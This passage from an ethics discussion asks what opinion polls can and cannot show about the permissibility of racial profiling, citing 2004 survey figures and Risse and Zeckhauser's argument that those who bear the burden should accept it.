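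A majority can be mistaken about what is permissible, as majorities in favour of segregation were. We also can't tell from the survey answers how people reached them. Someone who thinks profiling is justified at airports may see nothing wrong with it there, or may think that preventing a hijacking outweighs a real wrong. Greater support for profiling at airports than in shops fits the view that the wrong can be outweighed, but respondents in 2004 may also have been picturing different groups in the two places.

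Polls are more useful for estimating the harms of profiling, because widespread opposition makes resentment and distrust more likely. They also help show whether the people who would carry the burden accept it, as Risse and Zeckhauser want. In 2004 only 23 per cent of Black respondents (margin of error 8 points) thought profiling motorists was justified. Majority support among them would have strengthened Risse and Zeckhauser's argument, but Randolph could still have asked why his neighbours' answers should count as his consent.
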